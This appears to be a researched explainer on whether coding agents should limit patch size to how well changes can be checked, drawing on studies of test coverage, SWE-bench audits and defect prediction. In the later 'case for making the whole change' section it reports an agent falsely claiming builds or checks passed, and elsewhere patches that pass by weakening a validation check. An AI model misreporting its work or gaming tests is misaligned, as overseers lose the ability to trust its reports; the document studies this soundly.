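# Should coding agents make smaller changes when they cannot check them?

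## What does it mean to match the size of a change to the checks available?

A coding agent is a large language model that reads, edits and often runs software in a loop, using tools such as a file editor and a command line. A programmer gives it a request in ordinary language, and it returns a patch, which is the set of lines added, removed or altered. In most shared projects, somebody then submits the patch as a pull request for review before it joins the main code.

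Programmers rely on checks to catch errors in a patch that nobody notices at first. A check is anything that can show a patch to be wrong before people depend on it, such as a compiler, a type checker, a test, a trial run, or a reviewer. Many of the lines that agents edit are not covered by tests, and some are in projects that the agent cannot run. One proposal for such cases is that the agent should limit the size of its change according to how well anyone can check it. It may rewrite code freely when the tests are good, but should change only a few lines when there are none. The reasoning is that any changed line could hide an error, and that a small patch is easier to read and undo.

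### How an agent arrives at a patch

Willison's *How coding agents work* describes a coding agent as a language model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and tools in a loop. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, such as a search for the word "tax" across the project, the surrounding software runs it and puts the result into the model's next input. The model can then request another tool to open a file, replace lines or run the tests. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's own agent, which calls tools and updates its plan based on the results until it returns an output.

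This loop doesn't guarantee that the change works. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's agent Claude Code, warns that the agent stops when the work looks done, and that without a check it can run, it has no other signal. If it has a command that returns pass or fail, it can run that, read the result and try again. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 runs by four models over 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check accepted 44% of it.

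### What each kind of check can catch

In an invented example, a company charges 7.5% tax on its invoices. The exact tax on a $19.99 item is $1.49925, which rounds to $1.50, but the billing function drops everything after the second decimal place and charges $1.49. A customer's accountant has complained about the missing cent. The project has a type checker, but no test runs this function.

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker verifies that functions receive and return the kinds of values specified in their declarations. Both can find errors in lines that no test reaches, but they won't find the missing cent, because 1.49 and 1.50 are both numbers.

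A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of test. A reproduction test fails on the faulty program and passes once the bug is fixed. A regression test checks that behaviour that should stay the same has not changed. A project's existing tests are mostly regression tests, since nobody wrote them with the new bug in mind. They may also run a line of code without checking its result. For example, a test that produces an invoice and confirms only that the file opens would run the tax calculation but miss a one-cent error in it.

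Where no test exists, the agent can write one, but the test may contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. If the agent wrongly assumes that tax should round down, it will write both the function and the test that way. Wu and colleagues discuss an experiment on 449 tasks that measured this problem in two older models. Among patches that passed machine-written tests, 50 of 229 (21.8%) by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) by GPT-4o failed tests that the experimenters had held back. Further rounds of repair raised those shares slightly, to 25.5% and 35.9%. They also raised the number of patches that passed both sets of tests, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. The machine-written tests therefore did help, although more bad patches passed them too.

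*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies a harder standard, which is whether an agent's tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration reproduced the original bug on 59.29% of tasks but sorted every sampled patch correctly on only 9.21%. Misjudging a single patch fails the whole task, so the second figure makes the tests look worse than they would in daily use. Agents also rely on mocks, objects that replace a real component such as a payment service during a test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that they add proportionally more mocks than other authors do, 36% against 28%, even within the same repository. A test full of mocks can pass even when the real components don't work together. One practitioner in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) offers a simple partial remedy: "That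 test should fail if you revert the implementation." This rules out tests that check nothing, but a test based on a misreading would still meet the requirement.

A trial run means executing the program and looking at its output. It exposes crashes and gross errors under fairly realistic conditions, but only on the inputs someone tried. Nobody has written down the right answer beforehand, so a person checking an invoice, for example, must already know that the tax should be $1.50.

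Human reviewers can bring knowledge that isn't in the code, such as what the tax office requires or which other team depends on a function. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to judge 296 pull requests by AI agents. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software issues with tests attached. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed those tests. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were merely badly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. The adjustment for noise matters because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged years before,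 so although review catches problems that tests miss, two reviewers may well not catch the same ones.

### Passing and being correct

Wu and colleagues call a patch plausible when it passes a given set of tests. To be correct, the patched program must also do what people intended on every input it will receive, and a finite set of tests samples only some of those inputs.

A plausible patch to the billing function could easily be wrong. Suppose the agent replaces the truncation with Python's built-in rounding and writes a test for the $19.99 item, which passes. Python's built-in function rounds an exact tie to the nearest even digit, but suppose the tax rules require ties to be rounded up. The tax on a $3.00 item is exactly 22.5 cents, so the new code charges 22 cents when the rules require 23.

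*Decided or Open?* (2026) states that tests can show that a patch is wrong, but passing them does not show that it is right. Failures also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the task never mentioned. Others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed, which human reviewers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

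Sometimes nobody can say what the correct behavior would be. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 accepted patches. An automatic comparison flagged 260 of them as behaving differently from the developers' own fixes. The auditors inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

### Three patches for one missing cent

An agent could respond to the accountant's complaint by changing the one line that truncates. It could instead rewrite the whole 40-line function, which also handles discounts and refunds, or restructure the billing module, moving 400 lines into new files with new names.

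| Patch | What a type checker could catch | What a test could catch | What a reviewer could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | Almost nothing, since the old and new lines return the same type | The missing cent; the wrong tie rule only if the test includes a tie | The wrong tie rule, given knowledge of the tax rules |
| 40-line rewrite | A missing argument, or a branch that returns no value | An altered discount or refund, if a test covers that case | A discount that now comes off after tax instead of before |
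| 400-line restructuring | Other parts of the program that still call the old names | Faults between the new parts, if a test runs a whole invoice | A poor design; a single altered condition among moved lines is easy to miss |

A larger patch can contain more errors that a type checker would catch, but these are mostly mismatches between parts of the code. The type checker would miss the discount that moved to the wrong side of the tax, because every value still has the right type.

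Payment code may deserve stronger checks whatever the size of the patch. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) suggests that high-risk payment logic should get at least independent verification and a property, fuzz or concurrency test. A property test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. For the billing function, the rule might be that the charge never differs from the exact tax by more than half a cent. That would catch the truncation and many botched rewrites, but not the wrong tie rule, because 22 and 23 cents are both exactly half a cent from 22.5.

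### Three forms of the proposal

The simplest form is a fixed cap on how many lines an agent may change when no check exists, perhaps ten. This would allow the one-line fix but not the other two patches. The rule is easy to state and enforce, but it depends heavily on what counts as a check. The billing project has a type checker, so taken literally, the cap never applies there. The rule makes sense only if it counts just the checks that could expose the error at issue. Even then, one weak test would lift the cap entirely.

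A graded limit avoids an abrupt cutoff. Let *d* be the probability that the available checks reveal a given defect, and let *s* be the number of changed lines. The rule is *s* ≤ *L*(*d*), where *L* rises with *d*. Nobody observes *d* directly, so practical designs use stand-ins for it. *CCCE* (Parimi, 2026), a proposed system for maintaining company software, combines the scope of a change, the share of code without tests and four other factors into a risk score between 0 and 1. With enough confidence in the change, a score below 0.3 lets it proceed with automated validation. Between 0.3 and 0.6, it may do so only if tests cover more than 75% of the project. Size is only one of the six factors, so a long patch can still pass if the others indicate low risk.

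*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system, RADAR, which Meta uses in production to decide which changes may enter the code without a human reviewer. A learned model ranks each change by its likelihood of causing harm. AI-written changes from sources with a clean record qualify if they fall in the safest 50%, while most others must fall in the safest 20%. Fixed rules and an AI reviewer must also approve each change. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth of that for other changes. Because RADAR selects low-risk changes, these figures suggest that it selects well, but they do not show what human review would have added. RADAR sets no line limit as such, and a large but trivial clean-up can pass.

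Other designs reverse this relation, so that the size or reach of a change determines the checks it needs. One practitioner in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* follows the rule "Bigger changes always get tests." *Assay* (2026) calls for tests on the changed modules when a change has little reach, and adds human approval at the top level. If a module's language has no test runner, it accepts a build and a type check instead, so that every change can be approved. The graded limit would require the agent to do less in that situation.

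In the third form, an agent may draft a large unchecked change, but a person must apply it. At the lowest level of *Soei* (2026), a scheme that grants agents more autonomy as evidence accumulates, the agent proposes code and a human applies every change. Claude Code's plan mode is stricter, since the agent reads files and writes a plan without editing anything. This form keeps all of the agent's ideas but leaves the checking to a person, who then has to read 400 lines of billing code.

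### The case for making the whole change

The main opposing view is that an agent should make whatever change the task needs and report what it did not check. Its supporters can point out that line count is a crude measure of danger, as the one-line fix with the wrong tie rule shows. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) instead bases approval on how far a mistake would spread and how easily it could be reversed. A breaking change to a public interface needs human approval however short it is, while an agent may freely restructure the inside of its own component. Under that rule, the 400-line billing patch could go through without human approval if its outward behaviour stayed the same, but nobody can confirm that without tests.

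Supporters also argue that people can check code without reading it. Willison (2026) argues that looking over every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an agent running OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol changed 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines, with no tests to judge the result and no human code review. The agent first revised a written specification against the existing code 14 times, then compared the new code with the frozen specification in 17 passes. The operator only skimmed the specification. Repeated passes can find places where code and specification disagree, but all 17 could miss a wrong tie rule in the specification itself.

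Another argument is that mistakes can be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that version control exposes every change and that programmers can often undo a failed one. This argument is good for a prototype but weaker for billing software, because undoing a patch does not recall invoices that have already been sent.

The opposing view also depends on the agent's report being true. *AgentLens* (2026) reviewed 32 conversations with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found several tasks that ended with the project in a broken or contradictory state, although the agent had claimed that builds or static checks passed. Anthropic advises asking for the command and what it returned as evidence, instead of accepting assurances. That helps with checks the agent ran, but is less useful for finding out which checks it should have run and didn't.

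### The size a task requires and the size an agent chooses

Much of the disagreement shrinks once we separate the changes a task requires from those the agent chooses to add. A task requires only the smallest patch that fully does what the request asks. Anything beyond that is the agent's choice and is usually called over-editing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring guide based on a similar distinction, with scores from 4 for a change that is "minimal and sufficient" to 0 for a restructuring too large to review.

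Fixing the missing cent takes one line, so nearly all of the 40-line and 400-line patches is unnecessary. A limit that removes the excess still gives the user everything they asked for, and even people who hold the opposing view have little reason to object. But if the company asks for separate tax rates in 30 regions and the job really takes 400 lines, a cap blocks the work itself. The agent can submit the change as a proposal or build some checks first. It can also split the job into ten patches of 40 lines, but that leaves just as many unchecked lines unless somebody tests or reviews each patch before the next one arrives.

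The request does not always show how large the change needs to be. If the refund function truncates the same way, a one-line fix to the invoice leaves the company charging $1.50 in tax and refunding $1.49. An agent under a strict line limit has a reason to stop there. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) recommends a routine that guards against this. The agent writes a failing test where it can, applies the minimal patch, runs the nearby tests, and then explains what the fix does not address.

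## How much checking do agents' changes receive?

Setting a graded limit on patch size requires an estimate of *d*, the probability that the available checks reveal a given defect. Researchers have measured several quantities relevant to *d*, including the share of new lines that tests execute and the share of accepted patches that turn out to be wrong.

### How many of the new lines do tests run?

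*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public collection of agents' contributions to GitHub projects. Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed code outside the test files, 49.6% also changed tests.

The researchers then measured diff coverage, the share of a patch's added executable lines that at least one test runs. If a patch adds ten such lines to the billing function and tests run six of them, its diff coverage is 60%. For each merged pull request, they ran the project's whole test suite on the finished code and recorded which lines it reached. If the agent had changed any tests, they removed those changes and ran the suite again to see how much the project's existing tests reach by themselves. The difference between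 the two runs is the coverage that the agent's tests add.

Existing tests ran 61.5% of the agents' new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In the median Java pull request, they ran 71.1% of the new lines, and in about a third of Java pull requests they ran all of them. In Python the median was zero, because they ran none of the new lines in 64.8% of pull requests. If the tests pass on one of those pull requests, that shows only that the change didn't break anything the tests already check.

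Differences in the kind of work may explain part of the gap between the languages. More than half of the Python pull requests that included tests were new features. Existing tests ran only 18.3% of the new lines in those features, compared with 36.4% in bug fixes. The Java figures were 39.7% for features and 74.8% for fixes, though the sample included only 17 Java features. A bug fix usually alters code that the project already tests, while a new feature adds code that existing tests weren't written to cover. This is a problem for a graded limit, because features are also the work most likely to need a lot of code.

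The agents' own tests raised diff coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. But coverage rose in only 35.9% of these Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In 42.2% of the Java pull requests without a gain, coverage could not rise because existing tests already ran every new line. That was true of only 8% in Python, where 74.8% of the pull requests without a gain added tests that did not reach the agent's changes.

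Error handling received especially little testing. Tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines inside try-catch blocks, which deal with failures such as a lost connection to a payment service, and 86.0% of those in Java, though the Java figure comes from just 43 lines. The gap between error handling and other code was modest in Python, where tests also missed 73.6% of method calls and 63.1% of assignments, but much larger in Java, where they missed only 16.1% of assignments. Error-handling code runs only when something else has gone wrong, so an ordinary trial run is unlikely to reach it either.

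These coverage figures come only from projects that the researchers could build. They considered repositories with at least ten pull requests by agents, and could build and measure 10 of the 14 Java repositories and 34 of the 55 Python ones. That left 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. The measured Java projects were much smaller than those in the full sample (a median of 29,000 lines, compared with 102,000), so the Java results may not hold for large systems. The measured Python projects resembled the rest of their sample. If an agent could not build the other 25 projects either, it would have had no test results for them.

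### Do agents already make larger changes when they add tests?

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,500 pull requests in AIDev from projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the later rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which first appears in the data in May and produced over two thirds of July's pull requests. The share of Codex's pull requests that changed test files rose from 31% in May to 58% in July, while the share for Cognition's agent, Devin, stayed near a third.

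Pull requests with tests were also much larger. Haque and colleagues measured size as churn, meaning lines added plus lines deleted, and they included test lines. Dividing total churn by 1 + *r*, where *r* is the median ratio they report of test churn to other churn, gives a rough estimate of the churn outside the tests. For Codex, 133 / (1 + 0.61) is about 83 lines.

| Agent | Median churn without tests | Median churn with tests | Estimated churn outside the tests | Merge rate without tests | Merge rate with tests |
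|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 183 | 1,736 | 1,220 | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| Codex | 39 | 133 | 83 | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Copilot | 49 | 323 | 173 | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Cursor | 139 | 852 | 600 | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| Devin | 78 | 335 | 215 | 60.6% | 44.1% |

After the correction, changes with tests were still 2.1 to 6.7 times as large as changes without them. The correction is rough because the pull request with the median size may not have the median test ratio. Suppose three pull requests have 100, 200 and 900 lines of churn, with test ratios of 1, 3 and 0.5. Their churn outside the tests is 50, 50 and 600 lines, so the true median is 50. Dividing the median size by one plus the median ratio gives 200 / 2 = 100, twice the true median. An error that large would remove nearly all of the gap for Codex, but not for Claude Code or Cursor.

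The kind of task may also matter, since small documentation edits rarely need tests and lower the median for changes without them. Haque and colleagues give separate figures for about 4,300 pull requests that developers linked to an issue, such as a bug report or feature request. For these, the same correction leaves a ratio of between 2.0 and 7.7, so documentation edits probably don't explain the whole gap.

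Agents therefore tend to make larger changes when they also write tests, roughly as a graded limit would require. This doesn't show that they choose the size of a change based on the checks available. A new feature needs more code and also gives an agent more reason to write tests. Or the agent may have written a large patch first and added tests because it was large. In either case, the tests did not exist when the agent decided how much to change.

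Tests made little difference to whether maintainers merged a pull request, except for Devin's, which they merged less often when tests were included. Half of the Codex pull requests closed within about two minutes of opening, with or without tests. That left little time for review, though some developers may have read the code before opening the pull request.

### Comparing agents with people in the same project

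Half of agents' code changes come without tests, but people often leave tests out too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 pull requests that involved an agent with 95,759 that showed no trace of one, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. Across all the repositories combined, 60.1% of the agent group and 59.4% of the human group changed tests. Within a single repository, and for changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request changed tests were 1.65 times higher if an agent had taken part. In a typical repository, 55.0% of pull requests involving an agent changed tests, compared with 45.8% of the others.

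An invented example shows how pooling can hide such a difference. In one project, people include tests in 80% of their pull requests and agents in 85%. In another, the rates are 30% for people and 40% for agents. Agents include tests more often in both projects. But if people submit 80 pull requests to the first project and 20 to the second, while agents submit 20 and 80, the pooled rates are 70% for people and 49% for agents, because most of the agents' work went to the project where tests are less common. The real data had a similar imbalance, so the pooled figures partly reflected which projects use agents.

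Individual repositories also differ a lot from the averages. Agents' pull requests changed tests more often than people's in 272 repositories and less often in 114. A company would need to look at its own projects to know how its agents behave.

More frequent testing did not clearly lead to better coverage. Milanese and colleagues obtained coverage data for 3,619 pull requests with test changes, from 95 repositories. When these also changed production code, the full test suite ran 51.3% of the new production lines in a typical repository if an agent had taken part, and 48.1% otherwise. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 percentage points in people's favour to 8.9 in the agents' favour. Dipongkor and colleagues found much higher coverage, 86.1%, for Java pull requests with tests. Their sample was only 64 pull requests from more popular projects, so about 50% coverage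 is probably a better guess for an ordinary Java repository.

Coverage was also worse in larger changes. In the human pull requests, tests ran about 61% of the new lines in 10-line changes but 42% in 1,000-line changes, and the agents' pull requests followed the same trend. Large changes more often come with tests, but those tests cover a smaller share of the code. A graded limit would instead require better coverage before a larger change goes ahead.

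Some tests run code without checking anything, so they fail only if the code crashes. Milanese and colleagues found no explicit check in 6.4% of the test functions added in agents' pull requests and 10.6% of those added in people's. Some of these functions call a helper function that does the checking, so the real shares are probably lower, especially for people, whose tests use helpers somewhat more often.

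### How much does a passing test prove?

SWE-bench is useful for studying what passing tests miss. For each task, the benchmark includes the patch that the project's developers eventually accepted, so researchers can compare an agent's patch with it. The agent never sees the tests that decide whether it succeeded.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) is the audit of 877 accepted patches that Wu and colleagues discuss. The patches came from three systems of late 2024 and early 2025. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

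They then built PatchDiff, a tool to find differences between the agent's patch and the developers' patch that the developers' tests would miss. It gives a language model both patches and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. The auditors ran each such test 20 times on both versions to discard tests with unstable results. Of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged, 215 had passed every test the developers had written.

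One of the faulty patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy wrongly reported "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" for ordinary points when users switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch made SymPy skip its check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the error and the tests passed, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to forbid. The patch added only one condition, so almost any size limit would have allowed it.

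The auditors inspected 77 patches by hand and extrapolated from the clearly incorrect ones to estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong. In 21 of the 77, the agent's patch differed from the developers' because it changed behaviour that they left alone, and in only four because it left out a change that they made.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked patches from the benchmark's December 2024 public leaderboards. They used GPT-4o to write extra tests, then manually reviewed any case where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. In one task, a plotting function had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test removed data from both at once, so it accepted a patch that crashed when only one input had missing data.

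Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, two overlapping subsets of the benchmark. Of the patches that had passed those tasks, 28.4% in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. The rates for the whole benchmark would be much lower. They also found that the program that reads the test logs misread some results that ran over several lines. Correcting it exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which their new tests had also caught. Together, the two problems accounted for 345 false passes. An agent that relies on a script to summarise its test output could be misled in the same way.

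Stricter tests reject even more patches. In SWE-ABS, a project Wu and colleagues describe, strengthened tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041). Some of those rejections may be mistaken. Before counting them, the project's researchers had to revise new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to the developers' own patch.

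The error rate among accepted patches depends on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how many wrong patches the tests catch, so an 11% error rate does not mean that tests catch 89% of defects. The three systems that Wang and colleagues audited made 1,500 attempts, of which the tests accepted 877 and rejected 623. If every rejected patch was wrong, and so were 11% of the accepted ones (about 96), then the tests stopped 623 of 719 wrong patches, or 87%. Suppose a better agent makes only 100 wrong patches in 1,500 attempts and the tests again stop 87 of them. Then 13 of 1,413 accepted patches are wrong. That error rate is less than 1%, more than ten times lower than before, although the tests catch the same share of wrong patches.

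The 87% is also too high for everyday work. Developers wrote many of the benchmark's tests for the specific bug being fixed, after they knew how to fix it. An agent working on a new issue has only the project's existing tests and any it writes itself, and a patch can pass the agent's own tests but fail independent ones.

### Tests that lock in a fault

An agent can raise diff coverage by writing tests for its new lines. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens if the code already contains a mistake. They took 145 merged pull requests from the Python projects SciPy (a scientific library), Qiskit (a quantum-computing framework) and pandas (a data-analysis library). They made small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. Each altered version is called a mutant, and a test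 that passes on the original code but fails on the mutant is said to kill it.

The researchers kept the mutants that existing tests had missed but some other test could kill. For each one, they gave the faulty code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and asked for a test of the lines that the pull request had changed. The model could run its test and revise it over up to six turns. Depending on the project, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. Most of the others either gave the same result on both versions because they never triggered the fault, or failed on both for other reasons.

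One of the SciPy mutants reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test that expected the error. Similarly, an agent that writes tests for the original billing function might record $1.49 as the expected tax on a $19.99 item. That test would run the faulty line and raise test coverage. It would also fail once somebody corrected the charge to $1.50, and a later agent might respond to the failure by undoing the fix.

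Tools that generate missing tests usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. In this experiment, that rule would have discarded all the tests that exposed a fault and kept the ones that passed only on the faulty version. At the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, 83% to 91% of those tests still passed only on the faulty version. The developers' own tests had later caught the fault in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in 6.1% of the Qiskit cases and 7.6% of the pandas cases.

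The experiment shows a real danger but not how often it arises in practice. The researchers planted every fault and chose ones that the existing tests missed. Nobody reviewed the generated tests. The model worked from the code, so it had little information about what the developers intended. A stronger model with a written specification would probably generate fewer tests that enforce faulty behaviour.

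### Which measure comes closest to detection probability?

The presence of tests in a pull request is a poor estimate of *d*, since most of the Python pull requests with tests gained no coverage from them. Whether a pull request was merged is no better an estimate, because agents' pull requests without tests were merged about as often as those with them. Error rates from benchmark audits are available only after the work is done, and they depend on the agent as well as the tests. An agent could compute the two remaining measures, diff coverage and the share of mutants that tests kill, while it works.

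Diff coverage is cheap, since it takes one run of the test suite, but it gives only the chance that a test reaches a defect. The test must then notice the defect too. If *c* is the probability that a test runs the faulty line, and *k* is the probability that some test fails once the line has run, then

*d* = *c* × *k*.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) makes the same distinction by reporting both the share of all mutants that tests kill and the share they kill of the mutants they reach. If tests run 60% of a patch's new lines and detect two thirds of the defects in those lines, diff coverage is 60% but *d* is 40%. The two would be equal only if the tests detected every defect they reached.

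Even *c* can be lower than diff coverage suggests. The two match only if defects are spread evenly over the new lines, and defects may well be more common in error handling, which tests cover least. Diff coverage also doesn't count lines the agent should have written but didn't. If an agent fixes the invoice and forgets that the refund function truncates in the same way, tests could run every line of the patch without revealing the omission. Low diff coverage is therefore more informative than high diff coverage. When no test runs any of the new lines, the tests cannot catch a mistake in them, though a type checker or a reviewer still might.

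Mutants give a more direct estimate, because they show whether tests fail when the code contains a fault. In the code around the pull requests that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, existing tests killed 58.6% of the mutants in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Some of the surviving mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them. Excluding the survivors that no other test killed raises the figures to about 78%, 74% and 21%. The true values probably lie between the two sets. Both sets may be somewhat low for these projects as a whole, since the researchers picked pull requests that existing tests did not fully cover.

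*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compared two sets of tests on 1,962 mutants (versions with a small deliberate bug) of code that agents had changed in SWE-bench Verified. The existing tests in the test files that agents edited caught 45.6% of the mutants. The benchmark's held-back tests, which include those that developers wrote for the real fix, caught 77.1%. Running the rest of each project's test suite might have raised the lower figure, but an agent that assumed its changes would be checked as well as the benchmark checks them would still be likely to overestimate *d*.

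An agent could make such an estimate before it edits anything. It would create mutants of the function it plans to change, run the tests on each one, and use the share that the tests kill as its value of *d*. The billing function would score zero, since no test runs it. Charoosaei and colleagues needed about 420 mutants per pull request. Testing that many would be slow in a project with a long test suite, so an agent might try only 20 and get a rougher estimate. If the tests killed 10 of the 20, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

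The method works only if the agent can run the project, and for a new feature the agent must write the code before it has anything to mutate. Mutants also resemble small slips more than misunderstandings. A test suite that kills every mutant of the tax calculation could still accept the wrong rule for ties if whoever wrote the expected values had misread the tax rules.

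## Are larger changes more likely to be wrong?

A graded limit is based on the assumption that a longer patch is more likely to contain a mistake. Researchers were measuring how defects vary with the size of a change long before coding agents existed, and most of the findings since then agree with that assumption. It is much harder to show that an agent would make fewer mistakes if it wrote less.

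### Evidence from human programmers

Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, used a software project's records of changes and defects to estimate that a one-line change has a less than 4% probability of introducing an error. The true rate may be higher, because the records include only the errors that somebody found. The estimate is also an average over jobs that programmers were able to finish in one line.

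*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei et al., 2013) used data from 11 projects to predict whether a change would introduce a defect, based on several properties, including the number of lines it added. The aim was to warn programmers as soon as they submitted a risky change, while they still remembered why they had written it. The predictions were right for 68% of changes and caught 64% of those that introduced defects. With 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change, reviewers could find 35% of the defective ones, compared with roughly 20% if they chose changes at random.

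The size of a change can help predict defects without causing them, because programmers make more mistakes on complicated jobs, which also tend to need long changes. A reviewer deciding where to look can use size as a guide whether or not it causes defects. But limiting patch size prevents defects only if size itself causes some of them.

### Successful and failed patches by the same agent

*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks in Scorch, a framework of about 11,000 lines of Python for computing with tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers). All but five tasks asked for a new feature. An attempt succeeded only if every test in the project then passed, including any the agent had added. The agents were told not to run the tests, although Claude 4.7 did so in 33 of its 129 successful attempts. Many of the agents' patches were therefore large changes that the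 agent had never tested.

| Agent | Tasks passed | Median lines changed, passing patches | Median lines changed, failing patches | Median edits, passing attempts | Median edits, failing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 64.8% | 808 | 897 | 11 | 10 |
| Codex 5.5 | 58.8% | 693 | 774 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.7% | 800 | 690 | 8 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4 | 38.7% | 591 | 854 | 6 | 13 |
| Codex 5.3 | 36.2% | 485 | 758 | 5 | 13 |
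| Gemini 3.1 | 31.7% | 324 | 418 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 334 | 518 | 11 | 12 |

For six of the seven agents, the median failing patch was between 11% and 56% longer than the median passing one. For the seventh, Claude 4.6, it was 14% shorter. Between agents, though, longer patches went with more success. Claude 4.7 passed the most tasks and wrote the longest successful patches, while Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3 passed the fewest and wrote the shortest. An 800-line patch would be a bad sign from Codex 5.3 but an ordinary success from Claude 4.7, so setting the same line limit for all agents would make little sense.

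These figures measure the size of the agent's patch, which includes both the lines the task required and any the agent chose to add. TensorBench has no reference patches to separate the two. The grading may also penalize long patches, because an agent that writes more tests adds more lines and creates more tests that its patch can fail. In 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failures, the patch passed at least 90% of the agent's own tests.

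Security fixes show a similar gap. In *AgenticRepair*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a system on GPT-5.2 and tested it on 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. A patch succeeded if it compiled and stopped the original attack input from causing a memory error. The system repaired 220 vulnerabilities. Successful patches changed a median of 32 lines in one file, while failed ones changed a median of 47.5 lines in two files. Only two of the 15 patches over 500 lines succeeded, compared with 218 of the 283 shorter ones (77%).

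But 53 of the 80 failures occurred because the system wrote out its changes in a corrupt or incomplete form that the version-control tool could not apply, not because of how the new code behaved. Eight of these were in one project, exiv2, where the failed patches had a median length of about 2,000 lines. Length may well have contributed, since a longer patch gives the system more chances to make a formatting error or stop halfway. Fu and colleagues suggest checking that a patch is intact before applying it, which would deal with the problem without shortening the patch. Like the TensorBench figures, theirs are for patch sizes that the agent chose, which depended partly on what the task required.

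### Hard tasks and repeated revision

Suppose the company with the billing function gives an agent 100 jobs that need one line each and 100 that need 400 lines each. The agent gets 90 of the short jobs and 40 of the long ones right. Its median successful patch is one line long and its median failed patch is 400 lines long, even though it never wrote more lines than a job required. A 50-line cap would block the 60 faulty long patches, but it would also block the 40 good ones and let the ten faulty one-line patches through.

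Task difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the size of a patch and its chance of failing. Researchers who do not account for it can mistake the effect of hard tasks for the effect of long patches.

Failure can also make a patch longer. An agent that has misunderstood a bug may try one repair, find that it doesn't work, and add another without removing the first. The misunderstanding then causes the extra lines, and limiting the size of the patch would not help the agent understand the bug. The number of edits roughly indicates when this happens. In TensorBench, the three Codex agents made 1.6 to 2.6 times as many edits in failed attempts as in successful ones, which suggests that they kept revising. Qwen3 made almost the same number of edits in both, even though its failed patches were 55% longer. Its failures may have come from tasks that needed more code.

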